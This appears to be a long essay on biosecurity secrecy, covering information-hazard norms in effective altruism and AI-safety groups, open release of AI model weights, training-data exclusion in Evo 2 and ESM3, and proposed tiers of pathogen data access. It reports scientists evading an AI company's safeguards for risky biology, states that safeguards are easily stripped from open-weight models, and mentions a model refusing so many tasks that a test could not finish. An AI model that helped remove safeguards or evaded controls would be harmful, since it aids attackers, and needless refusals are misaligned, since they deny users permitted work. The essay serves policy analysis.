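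Companies now also hold some of this information. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described five cases in which working scientists had evaded its controls while using its models for potentially dangerous biological research. The company could not be certain whether any of them intended harm. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* that Anthropic expects AI providers to keep seeing signs of threats that governments cannot. Leong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that the company shared its findings with government authorities but withheld the scientists' names from the public, because exposure could jeopardize legitimate research. The government generally cannot classify such findings unless it owns or controls them, so a company has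 to decide who needs to know.

### What secrecy costs the people inside

Officials who keep threat information secret also make it harder for their colleagues to find mistakes. Tucker gives the example of mirror-imaging, in which analysts assume that an adversary would approach a technical problem as they would. If only a small group with similar training has access to the information, its members may all make that assumption, and specialists who could challenge it may not know that the group exists. Review inside an agency only partly solves this problem. When Tucker wrote, each agency policed its own compliance with the treaty, and the planned national advisory board on dual-use research had no authority over research that was classified from the start.

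Staff can challenge a classification decision, and the executive order forbids retaliation for doing so. A contractor whose formal challenge goes unanswered for 120 days may appeal to a panel drawn from several agencies. But only people with authorized access to the information can bring a challenge, so a biologist in the same workplace who lacks a need to know cannot use the procedure.

Classified information stays classified after a newspaper prints it, and contractors must keep protecting it until the agency tells them otherwise. If an employee downloads the leaked material, the contractor must notify the government. An outside scientist can therefore discuss leaked information more freely than the people who know most about it.

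Two of the experts interviewed by 80,000 Hours described similar problems with secrecy in biosecurity work generally, not only in classified programs. One suspected that other people's threat models contained severe mistakes but did not have enough information to identify them. This expert also found it hard to set priorities without a detailed account of the danger, and thought junior colleagues found it even harder. The other said that secrecy could make people overestimate a risk as easily as underestimate it.

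Outsiders have to take the resulting estimates on trust, as they did when officials gave a classified briefing during the dispute over H5N1 bird-flu research. Pearson, who directed biological and chemical weapons control at an arms-control organization, objected when a newspaper attributed microbiologists' doubts about biodefense policy to their lack of contact with intelligence agencies. He thought the real problem was that the government was making vital decisions with little serious national discussion of the threat, and he thought that discussion needed skeptical scientists.

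## Why effective altruists and AI-safety researchers limit discussion of biological threats

Effective altruists can't classify information, but by custom they avoid discussing biological threats. Many of them hold no secrets that an attacker could steal. They worry instead that people who imagine how someone might start a pandemic could think of a method that no attacker has considered, and then repeat it to others.

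### From a list of hazards to a rule for newcomers

Much of the vocabulary comes from Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011), which distinguished data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, from idea hazards, in which a general idea is enough for a capable person to work out the rest. Bostrom also described attention hazards, which can arise from information that is already public. An attacker has many possible methods to consider, and defenders who keep discussing their worst vulnerability shorten the search. But he warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the idea is valuable. He deliberately did not weigh these harms against the benefits of information, so his paper does not by itself justify silence.

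Lewis and colleagues found that both openness and secrecy can backfire. In 2001, Australian scientists trying to control mouse populations reported that their modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice. This raised fears that someone could alter smallpox in the same way. Some experts thought the paper should never have been published, while others said it had shown that a vaccine alone would be an inadequate defense and had prompted work on smallpox drugs.

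Secrecy did more harm in a 2013 case. Researchers announced a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralize. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed, which also limited the number of laboratories that could develop one. When other laboratories later received the bacterium, they found that an existing antitoxin worked after all.

Lewis and colleagues thought that the toxin's worst plausible use was as a weapon of terror, and that the benefits of at least limited disclosure might outweigh the risks. A vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization, so the case for publishing the mousepox result had to be stronger. They advised scientists to disclose information in whatever way most favors defenders over plausible attackers. Scientists who are unsure how dangerous a result is should usually be cautious, because underestimating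 a hazard does more harm than overestimating it.

For beginners, Bakerlee and Alexanian's *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* replaced this case-by-case judgment with a default of not exploring hazards at all. BlueDot Impact, which runs introductory courses, adapted the guidance for its pandemics course and last updated it in May 2024. Two of the Lewis paper's authors commented on the document. Tessa Alexanian is also the first author of the 2026 work on sequences of concern.

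Bakerlee and Alexanian tell newcomers not to brainstorm new ways of causing harm with biology, even as an exercise in finding weaknesses. They recommend using well-known historical examples, such as the 1918 influenza or the Soviet weapons program, and concentrating on defenses that work against many diseases. They also advise newcomers to consult someone more senior before publishing a blog post or organizing a hackathon. If a conversation becomes risky, they say anyone may interrupt it, substitute a historical example, or quietly change the subject to avoid drawing attention to the dangerous part.

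The guidance lists topics that its authors consider generally safe and, for some, marks where the danger begins.

| Generally safe to discuss | Better avoided |
|---|---|
| An imaginary virus that kills 99 percent of those infected and spreads like measles | The biology that could give a virus those traits |
| The fact that some DNA companies screen orders poorly | A list of the companies that do |
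| How well chatbots explain known biological weapons | Whether chatbots can invent new ones |

Bakerlee and Alexanian concede that a single discussion is unlikely to do much harm. They want a general norm because most people who work on pandemic preparedness do not focus on the most extreme scenarios, so well-intentioned reading groups could end up doing most of the world's brainstorming about those scenarios.

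Bakerlee and Alexanian also doubt that newcomers need the details. Better indoor air, protective equipment and wastewater monitoring would help against many pathogens, and they say they have set their own priorities mostly from historical cases. This is persuasive for someone choosing between careers in air filtration and arms control, but less so for someone designing a vaccine or a list of sequences for DNA screening, who has to know which threats the product should stop. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that people in a strong position to use hazardous information may have good reason to handle it.

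### Why biologists cannot simply copy computer security

People who come to biosecurity from software often find this caution strange. Computer-security researchers are supposed to attack new systems, publish what they find and teach others to find similar flaws. They commonly give the company responsible about 90 days to repair a flaw and then release the details. The deadline puts pressure on the company to fix the flaw, and other programmers learn from the published details to avoid the same mistake.

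A software engineer who had moved into biosecurity argued that this custom depends on what happens after disclosure. A software vendor can usually release a fix, and users have fairly cheap ways to protect themselves in the meantime. The human immune system has no vendor to issue fixes, and a vaccine or drug against one pathogen can take years. A general solution may be impossible, and protecting everyone in the meantime could be enormously expensive.

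The engineer imagined a world in which nobody had ever released a computer worm, and the few people who discovered serious software flaws had kept them to themselves. Computer security never developed as a field there, but driverless cars and robot surgeons now run on software as insecure as that of the early internet, and the programmers who wrote it are long gone. Publishing flaws in that world, as is customary today, could cause a catastrophe before anyone repaired the software. The engineer thought biology was in a similar position and regretted it, because open discussion would speed up the work.

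The argument is strong for weaknesses in human immunity but much weaker for weaknesses in institutions. A DNA company that fails to screen an order can change its procedures within weeks or months, much as a software vendor can fix a flaw. In 2006 journalists showed that they could order fragments of a viral genome, and Bakerlee and Alexanian think that publicizing this probably did more good than harm. So the first question about a biological vulnerability is whether anyone can fix it, and how soon.

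### The cost of publishing ten years early

Bakerlee and Alexanian support their default with an invented example. In it, a new weapon design accounts for 5 percent of the risk of a biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody discloses the design now, others will rediscover it and it will become widely known in exactly ten years, so the world will face the danger for 20 of the 30 years. If someone made it common knowledge today, the world would face the danger for all 30 years, which is 50 percent longer. They conclude that disclosure could add "2.5 percentage points" to the total 30-year risk.

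That figure is wrong. If the total 30-year risk is R, the design contributes 0.05 × R, and increasing that contribution by 50 percent adds 0.025 × R. Disclosure therefore raises the total risk by 2.5 percent, not 2.5 percentage points. If R were 10 percent, disclosure would raise it to 10.25 percent, an increase of 0.25 percentage points. The figure would be correct if the design alone had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, but the paper describes the design as 5 percent of the total risk.

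An extra 0.25 percentage points is still a 1-in-400 chance of a global catastrophe, and no reading group could justify imposing it. But that is the added risk from making the design common knowledge, which a remark in a seminar seldom does. If one remark in a thousand did, each would add a risk of about 1 in 400,000 on average. Someone could still reasonably refuse to take that chance, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a conversation.

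The result also assumes that each year adds the same risk. Disclosure adds the first ten years, which are the safest if the weapon is much harder to build now than it will be later. If the annual risk in that decade is one-fifth of the later annual risk, the extra decade counts as only two later years, and disclosure adds 0.5 percent of R. But an attacker who learned of the design early could spend that decade preparing, and today's defenses may be worse than future ones.

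Nobody knows the date of rediscovery either. At the example's constant rate, each year of early disclosure adds about 0.25 percent of R, so two years add about 0.5 percent and 20 years add about 5 percent. Bakerlee and Alexanian argue that the delay can be long even for simple ideas, since Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace did. They also warn that if 24 people keep an idea to themselves, a twenty-fifth can still release it, a problem called the unilateralist's curse. If each of the 25 independently had a 5 percent chance of publishing, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. This is a good reason to consult others before publishing, but it also means that an idea many people have had will probably come out soon, so any one person's silence delays it less.

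Finally, the example leaves out any defensive benefit. Suppose disclosure led to countermeasures that nobody would otherwise build. If they worked at once and cut the design's annual risk by a third, they would offset the risk added by disclosure, because 30 years at two-thirds of the risk equals 20 years at full risk. If they took ten years to build, they would have to halve the annual risk after that to offset it.

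Even this second case may favor disclosure too much, since defenders might start work anyway once the design became public in year ten. If they did, the world would face the equivalent of 15 years at full risk without early disclosure and 20 years with it. Telling only the people who could build a countermeasure looks better than either course, if they can keep the secret. Bakerlee and Alexanian accept that this will sometimes be right.

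### Objections from inside the movement

Some effective altruists think the caution has gone too far. In *Bioinfohazards*, written before the COVID-19 pandemic, Crawford, Adamson and Ladish complained that people ended discussions by saying "Info hazard!", even when the information was already available. Nobody could challenge the decision, because the reasons for it might also be hazardous.

Crawford and colleagues accept the basic worry because they think biosecurity researchers probably outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often more creative, so they may generate more dangerous ideas. They also worry about careless people. In 1997, a rabbit disease began to spread in New Zealand after the government refused to allow it for pest control, and the authorities believed farmers had smuggled it in.

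But they argue that secrecy can leave dangerous work unchallenged. In the early 1970s, a graduate student told other students that her laboratory might use a virus to carry bacterial DNA into mammalian cells. Another scientist heard of the plan and reminded her supervisor that the virus caused tumors in small animals, a danger the laboratory had not fully considered. If the student had treated the plan as too sensitive to mention, the scientist might never have warned the laboratory.

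Gregory Lewis replied in a comment on the post that concern about information hazards was often, perhaps usually, not the main reason for discretion. Biosecurity is a mature field with powerful stakeholders and long-running political disputes. An inexperienced person who publicly argues for a sensible policy can annoy the officials whose support the policy needs, or make it look foolish. Lewis had three degrees and about five years in medicine and public health, but still considered himself less experienced than most people at the expert meetings he attended. He often found that someone had already published his idea or was trying to carry it out.

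Spiracular, a pseudonymous co-author of the post, accepted much of this but said that several careful conversations about disease had ended early or turned into long discussions of information hazards. Spiracular thought many effective altruists understood that term better than the biology.

Both accounts can be true. Experienced people may keep quiet for political reasons, while newcomers copy their silence, thinking the reason is that the information is dangerous. The two reasons justify different behavior. Fear of offending an official is a reason to choose words carefully in public, but not to avoid discussing published research in private.

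Nonlinear, an organization that helps start projects within the movement, summarized a wider argument for openness by the writer Alexey Turchin. He would judge a public statement by whether better preparation improves the chance of survival more than the extra risk from attackers reduces it. He thought open discussion of possible threats would usually pass this test if people left out the technical details, because defenders need to know the full range of threats while an attacker needs only one, and plenty of dangerous biology is already published.

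Lewis argued that unskilled attackers may need someone else to supply the idea. In some cases that idea could be most of the danger, so leaving out technical details would not help much. He also pointed out that people can publish a secret later but cannot take back a publication. Lewis's argument is more convincing for a new idea than for a well-known one. Turchin's is stronger for broad categories of threat, which governments have to discuss in order to fund defenses.

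Nonlinear's researchers also recorded advice from the biologist Kevin Esvelt that people should not try to invent new pandemic-level threats. One of them, Florian Dorner, thought this sensible for most people but worried about blind spots if only attackers thought about such threats. Security agencies address this by giving the task to a small group of cleared staff. Bakerlee and Alexanian discourage even trusted private groups from trying it, because vetting people is difficult. They mention Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for Moscow, and Bruce Ivins, the Army scientist whom the FBI blamed for the 2001 anthrax letters.

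### Nondisclosure in AI safety

AI-safety researchers developed similar rules because they feared that their own discoveries would help companies build more powerful AI before anyone knew how to control it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, announced in *2018 Update Our New Research Directions* (2018) that its research would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that it would keep most results internal unless it specifically decided to release them. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction to the problem that its reporters had seen, at a time when AI researchers routinely posted preprints.

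MIRI explained the danger with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each answer, which makes errors easier to control but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's discoveries are like that, it should share them widely. Probability theory, by contrast, eventually helped people invent modern machine learning. A discovery like that might make AI more powerful as well as safer, and researchers can't easily tell in advance which kind a discovery will turn out to be.

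MIRI also wanted its researchers to stop censoring their own thoughts, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. It expected to lose little by withholding early results because it believed few outsiders could use them, but it admitted that the policy would make collaboration harder. The evidence that privacy helped was the researchers' own impressions, and outsiders could not check the quality of the private work.

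Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) is more detailed. The AI-safety company labels each project secret, private or public. Only named people may know about a secret project, and an appointed coordinator keeps track of all of them. The default is "need to know", a phrase taken from the security agencies, and the company said it would dismiss anyone who intentionally leaked information.

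Conjecture justified these restrictions with a calculation. If each of 30 employees has a 99 percent chance of keeping every secret, the chance that all of them do is 0.99³⁰, or 74 percent. At 95 percent each, it falls to 21 percent, and at 90 percent, to 4 percent. The company assumes that people leak independently, which may not be true if they share careless habits. Still, even a group that trusts all its members may have reason to limit who knows what.

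Conjecture's policy covers only information that could speed up the development of AI with broadly human-level abilities. It explicitly excludes risks to the company's reputation, which Lewis and Spiracular found were not clearly separated from information hazards in biosecurity. The policy also covers attention hazards, since employees may not reveal that Conjecture is interested in a published technique for training AI faster.

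MIRI's and Conjecture's policies restrict the sharing of research results, while Bakerlee and Alexanian's guidance also restricts speculation by people who have no results. The difference partly reflects who might misuse the information. MIRI and Conjecture worry mainly about skilled developers who could build on a technical insight. Biosecurity groups also worry about unskilled people who haven't thought of the idea themselves, so even an amateur's suggestion might do harm.

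### Signs of loosening since 2024

MIRI has since become much more outspoken. In its *April 2024 Newsletter*, MIRI announced that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, because it had grown more pessimistic about researchers learning to control advanced AI in time. MIRI described candor as a good default. According to *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, its leaders published a bestselling book that year arguing that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Its governance staff published a draft international agreement to stop companies and governments from building such AI.

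MIRI now discusses danger more openly, but this doesn't show that it or other AI-safety groups release technical findings more freely than before. MIRI can argue that AI will be lethal without explaining how to make it more capable, but a biologist who wants to convince officials that a particular pathogen could evade a vaccine may have to reveal how.

There is little public evidence that effective altruists relaxed their norms for discussing biology in 2025 or 2026. Bakerlee and Alexanian had already accepted some openness in 2024. They thought the published tests of whether AI models could help someone misuse biology were fairly responsible, because testers concentrated on known methods and the results could lead developers or policymakers to improve safeguards.

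## Open release of AI models and pathogen data

MIRI and Conjecture kept results to themselves, breaking with their field's custom of sharing papers, code and often the weights of finished models. Scientists who build AI models for biology have largely adopted that custom. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries. Of the 57 leading tools the analysts examined in detail, 82.5 percent had at least one open-source component.

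### The case for publishing weights

Machine-learning researchers want to check one another's results, as biologists do. A team that holds a model's weights can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model. If the team only rents access through a company's server, the company may alter or retire the model before then.

In May 2024, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* describing AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins and other molecules, but did not release the code. Biologists objected, and hundreds of scientists signed a letter of protest. Six months later, the company released the code and let academics apply for the model's weights.

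Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that many supposedly open releases omit the training data or part of the code. Other researchers can use the released weights to run and modify the model, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

Advocates of openness also say that outsiders find flaws the developer missed. In a July 24 open letter, Microsoft (2026) and other companies argued that a broad community can examine open-weight models, find their vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. They cited open-source software as proof that "transparency can be more secure than obscurity". Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI.

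The comparison with software is only partly right. Outsiders do find flaws in open models, and much of the evidence about weak safeguards comes from people who downloaded the weights and tested them. But users of ordinary software install a repaired version because the flaw endangers them, while someone who wants to misuse a model will keep the old version, since the flaw in its safeguards endangers other people.

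A third benefit is that people can use an open-weight model without going through a company. A hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patient records elsewhere. A virologist can ask it about a dangerous virus without first persuading a company that the question is legitimate. Hosted models sometimes refuse people who have good reasons for asking. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the safety nonprofit SaferAI could not finish a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 because the model refused so many tasks.

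Finally, open weights spread control of AI more widely. If a handful of companies control the best models, they can set prices, choose their customers and decide which research to allow, and a failure at one company affects everyone who depends on it. The signatories of the July letter warned against leaving critical technology with a few providers. Some of them have a commercial interest in open models. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that these models run on.

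Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, has the opposite interest, and critics accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Three days after the letter, its chief executive replied in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026). He denied that the company had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Few of his opponents would say that a model with dangerous capabilities should be public. In practice, the two sides disagree about how sure a developer must be that a model lacks such capabilities before releasing it, because the developer can't take a release back.

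### Why nobody can recall a released model

Once a developer posts a model's weights, people download them, share them and run them on their own machines. The developer can delete the original but can't reach the copies, and usually doesn't know who has them. The National Research Council said much the same about pathogen genomes in 2004. A company that instead keeps the weights on its own servers can fix a faulty safeguard for all its users at once.

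Developers can attach a license that forbids harmful uses, but they can do little to enforce it. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose license prohibited military use. Chinese researchers allegedly used its models for that purpose anyway.

Developers also cannot rely on safeguards inside the model. They train many models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has a model's weights can modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these safeguards as much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones. Many users have neither the skill nor a reason to remove them, so the main concern is a highly motivated attacker. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safeguards while adapting it for harmless work, and standard tests often fail to reveal this.

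A developer must also consider what people could do with the model later. Chan and colleagues note that connecting a model to software that plans tasks and operates other tools can give the combined system abilities that the model alone lacks. A model that passes every safety test at release could therefore become more useful to an attacker two years later, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.

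Few developers test for this kind of change. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all the evaluation practices they proposed for models that outsiders can modify, and most met none. This shows how little developers usually establish about a model before an irreversible release, though it is not evidence that they broke a promise, because the standards were new.

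### RAND's tests and their limits

In 2026 Steph Guerra and her colleagues at RAND tested several open-weight models for biological risk. In a RAND interview, she said that the models' capabilities were quite comparable to those of the most advanced models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost". She thought many capable actors could remove them.

SaferAI's results support the same conclusion. The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was only a few months behind leading closed models on biology and cybersecurity tasks. It refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI set. If open models stay this close behind, a closed model's safeguards may delay attackers' access to a given ability by only a few months.

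But these tests measure only the information a model will provide. Guerra called getting that information "one small step" on a long pathway. An attacker would still need materials, laboratory work and a means of release, and could fail at any stage. Guerra also said that researchers find it very hard to test the risk from beginning to end, so they test particular stages instead. Trials of whether chatbots help beginners with biological tasks have given mixed results.

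The Belfer Center, a research center at Harvard, agrees that physical barriers still matter but judges that they are weakening. If so, Guerra's caveat will become less reassuring over time. It is also less reassuring about trained scientists than about unskilled attackers. An unskilled person might fail in the laboratory even with good instructions, while a trained scientist might need only one missing piece of knowledge to succeed.

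Because no single barrier is reliable, RAND (2026) proposed nine measures to work together. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, including through safeguards for open models. The other six cover screening orders for biological materials, monitoring for misuse, and detecting and responding to an attack faster. Guerra thought safeguards inside models might stop a lone actor but would not slow a sophisticated state weapons program. Against a state, she put more hope in detecting an attack early and tracing it to its source.

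In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra also said that drug companies already restrict access to many of their biological tools and data because they are proprietary. She was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from universities. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5 percent of the tools that the earlier analysis classified as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The potentially dangerous tools were a small subset of the 57 tools examined, but the analysts also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how freely people could get it. This suggests that developers had not generally been restricting the riskier tools.

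### What Evo 2 and ESM3 left out

Some developers of biological AI models have tried to keep the most dangerous knowledge out of the weights they publish. The nonprofit Arc Institute and its collaborators trained Evo 2, a model that reads and writes DNA, on about nine trillion DNA letters from all domains of life. They excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Chan and colleagues describe the exclusion more narrowly, as covering viruses known to infect humans. The company EvolutionaryScale likewise kept viral proteins out of the training data for the open version of its protein-design model, ESM3.

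Excluding the viral sequences was unusual, because machine-learning developers normally want as much data as they can get and these sequences were free to download. The developers also gave up some performance. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* that the exclusion noticeably reduced ESM3's scores on virus-related tests. Evo 2 performed poorly at predicting how well mutated versions of human-infecting viruses would function.

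The developers intended these weaknesses, but they are a loss to vaccine researchers. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict which viral variants might escape immunity and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. A vaccine designer who downloads Evo 2 gets a model that performs poorly on these viruses. People studying crops or cancer are probably affected much less, because the reported weaknesses are on viral tasks.

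The exclusion is also not permanent. Chan and colleagues describe a study in which researchers restored part of Evo 2's missing ability after its release. The result was modest, but they conclude that filtering the data is not enough by itself. Filtering still means that an attacker has to find suitable data and know what to do with them, although viral genomes that are already public are easy to find.

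Another approach is to restrict access to the tools themselves. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (January 2026), written for NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello propose making riskier biological AI tools harder to access. Vaccine designers could still use a capable model under this system, but developers who adopted it could not publish the weights of their riskier models.

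### Five levels of pathogen data

A third approach is to restrict the data before anyone can train a model on them. In February 2026 a group of researchers proposed this in *Science* under the name Biosecurity Data Levels, and several of them also worked on the more detailed paper by Bloomfield and colleagues. They argue that computing power and programming skill are now widely available, while producing good biological data still takes a laboratory, money and expertise. Data may therefore be easier to control than models.

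Bloomfield and colleagues sort data into levels by what an AI model could learn from the data. These levels are unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels, despite the similar name.

| Level | What it covers | Condition of access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | None, though a provider may monitor use |
| 1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Managed access, with records of use |
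| 2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Proof of identity |
| 3 | Data on traits such as how easily a virus spreads or resists drugs, for families likely to infect humans | Approval of the particular use |
| 4 | Data on variants more dangerous than the natural virus, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Screening in advance, under the strictest controls |

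At level 1, the provider would record who used the data, ask what they planned to do with it, limit how much they could download at once and watch for unusual behavior. At level 2, users would also need a physical security key, and the data would carry hidden marks so investigators could trace a leak. Some of these tools are not ready. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that hidden marks do not reliably survive edits to a sequence.

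Levels 3 and 4 would rely on trusted research environments, secure computer systems that work much like the code-only access Smith and Sandbrink suggested. Staff would check results for dangerous sequences or instructions before they leave the system. The operator would not let users export the weights of AI models trained inside the system on highly hazardous data.

For those models, the proposal contradicts the custom of open release. Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless argue that it could help open-source developers overall. If attackers could not get the data needed to modify a model for harm, developers could release it with less worry and fewer built-in safeguards.

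The rules would apply only to new data, since nobody can withdraw the sequences already online. This makes the proposal realistic but limits what restrictions at level 1 could achieve, because an AI developer who could not get new virus sequences could still train on decades of old ones. Restrictions at levels 3 and 4 would probably achieve more, because detailed measurements of how mutations change a virus are scarcer and laboratories have yet to produce many of them.

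Level 1 would also affect the most scientists. Someone sequencing a new tomato virus would have to put the sequence under managed access instead of in an open database. Unlike GISAID's registration, this restriction would not be meant to protect the scientist's credit.

Scientists would classify a project before collecting any data, and a committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules, which would bind companies as well as government grantees. An act of Congress would also satisfy President Reagan's 1985 directive, which requires a statute for such restrictions. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues would have NIH start with its own rules, which might conflict with the directive.

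### The comparison with medical privacy

Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) described the proposal as treating certain biological data like sensitive health records, and said that more than 100 researchers had endorsed it. Bloomfield and colleagues write only that the researchers endorsed data controls in general, at a conference marking 50 years since the Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. The researchers did not necessarily agree to five levels or to any particular set of conditions.

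The privacy comparison shows that restricted data can still produce good science. Researchers in England study patient records through OpenSAFELY, a trusted research environment, and American researchers use a similar system for COVID-19 records. Both groups publish their findings without publishing the records. NIH has long required scientists to apply for access to individual human genetic data, and Guerra cites controls on human genome data as a precedent for managed access.

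The analogy between pathogen data and patient records is weaker in other respects. A hospital knows whose privacy it is protecting and can usually tell which details would identify the patient, but nobody can be nearly as sure which measurements of a virus would help an AI model design a more dangerous one. A single leaked collection of pathogen data could also endanger people everywhere, whereas the theft of one patient's file leaves other patients' privacy intact. This is a reason to protect pathogen data with stronger security than hospitals use, which would cost more.

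The health systems that Bloomfield and colleagues cite mostly run statistical analyses, which need far less computing power than training large AI models. The researchers concede that secure systems large enough to train these models would be expensive, and they ask Congress to help pay for them so that small laboratories can comply.

The complaints about access to human genetic data also show what could go wrong with controls on pathogen data. NIH's committees can take months to decide on a request, some of their decisions seem arbitrary or unclear to scientists, and appeals are difficult or impossible. Bloomfield and colleagues think the privacy rules failed on these points, so they propose deadlines and an independent appeal.

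### More data for AI, or less?

The proposal seems to conflict with earlier advice from the National Academies. In *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), an expert committee called for more biological data in forms that AI developers can readily use. The committee expected biological AI tools to keep learning patterns from large datasets, because scientists do not know the underlying rules well enough to build the tools without such data. The federal government's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, also aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets to speed up research.

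These positions conflict less than they appear to. Bloomfield and colleagues would leave the vast majority of biological data at level 0, where the government could collect and standardize it freely. They also hope that classifying data would improve its quality for training. Both sides accept that AI tools depend heavily on data. If the tools depend on it as heavily as the National Academies committee thought, withholding a dangerous subset should noticeably limit what they can do. The two sides disagree about new data on human viruses, which vaccine designers most want and Bloomfield and colleagues most want to control.

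The committee had also judged that existing tools could not design a new virus. If that were still true, restricting data would be less urgent. But in September 2025, months after the committee reported, Samuel King and colleagues announced that they had used Evo and Evo 2 to design complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a small, well-studied phage. When they built and tested the designs in the laboratory, 16 produced working phages.

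So the committee's judgment no longer holds for viruses in general, though it may still hold for the ones that worried the committee. King and colleagues started from a known phage with a tiny genome. According to Chan and colleagues, later work found that Evo 2's viable phage genomes stayed within a narrow range of known relatives. The host of a RAND podcast called the phages "entirely new viruses", which overstates their originality, although their sequences did differ substantially from those of natural phages.

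To cause a human pandemic, a virus would have to infect people, spread between them and get past their immune systems, which is far more than copying itself inside a bacterium. An unfamiliar sequence does not give it any of these abilities. In September 2026, Chan and colleagues wrote that they knew of no published study in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and shown in the laboratory that it worked. They also describe research in which Evo 2's longer sequences failed to reproduce important features of natural genomes. A fair revision of the committee's judgment is that AI tools can now design working variants of at least one simple virus, but nobody has publicly shown that they can do this for a dangerous one.

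The phages also support the idea that a model's abilities depend on its training data, which matters for whether data controls would work. Evo 2's developers had excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes from the training data, but not phages, which infect bacteria. The model succeeded with phages and did poorly on the viruses that had been excluded.

It also raises a problem for the five levels. Bloomfield and colleagues reserve their strictest controls for laboratory measurements of what viruses do, because they assume that sequences alone reveal too little. They acknowledge that sequences were enough for King and colleagues, among others. If future models can learn enough about human viruses from sequences alone, the most important data are at level 1, and much of that is already public. Bloomfield and colleagues say they would have to revise the framework in that case, and they call for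 experiments that add or remove particular datasets and measure the effect.

### Objections to the tiers

In 2004, the National Research Council committee failed to sort genome data usefully by risk, which counts against these levels. Bloomfield and colleagues have a better basis for sorting, because developers can now train a model with and without a dataset and compare the results. So far the group has only a few such comparisons, all concerning viruses, and it describes its categories as preliminary.

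The tiers would also reduce the openness that Cadwallader and colleagues defended. At levels 3 and 4, a skeptical scientist would need official approval to recheck a colleague's analysis. A trusted research environment could give reviewers access, but they would depend on the same officials who had approved the original work.

A strict American rule would also do little if scientists in other countries posted similar data freely. American scientists would then have to follow the controls without gaining the protection. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They cite the Human Genome Project as a precedent for international agreement on data. But its leaders were asking laboratories to share data, and any country that refused mostly hurt its own scientists. A country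 that refuses to restrict pathogen data may instead attract researchers and companies that find other countries' rules burdensome.

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a writer at the University of Virginia admired the controls proposed by Bloomfield and colleagues but wondered how they would have worked in the first days of the outbreak, when laboratories everywhere needed the new coronavirus's genome at once. The proposal would lift restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant and ongoing outbreak, which would have exempted that genome.

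The exemption would solve only part of the problem. In early January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak was, so somebody would have had to decide quickly, with little evidence, whether to grant the exemption. Vaccine designers also relied on earlier research on related coronaviruses, especially the one that causes MERS. Exempting only the outbreak pathogen would leave new data on its relatives restricted, so the Board would need to exempt the whole virus family or approve vaccine developers before an outbreak began.

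## Who decides what biologists may publish

The Pathogen Data Board that Bloomfield and colleagues want would take over decisions that biologists have mostly made for themselves. Biologists who defend self-regulation often cite a February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, in California. Scientists had recently learned to join DNA from different species, and in 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and other leading biologists asked researchers everywhere to suspend some of this work. Berg was the supervisor who had put off the tumor-virus experiment after another scientist's warning. At Asilomar, about 140 people, most of them scientists, agreed that most experiments could resume with precautions that matched the risk. NIH issued similar guidelines the next year.

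Asilomar is a weaker precedent for decisions about publishing. The participants worried about accidents, and the organizers left biological weapons off the agenda. Biologists showed that they could agree to pause risky experiments, but nobody asked them to withhold a result they already had.

### The editors' statement and the Fink report

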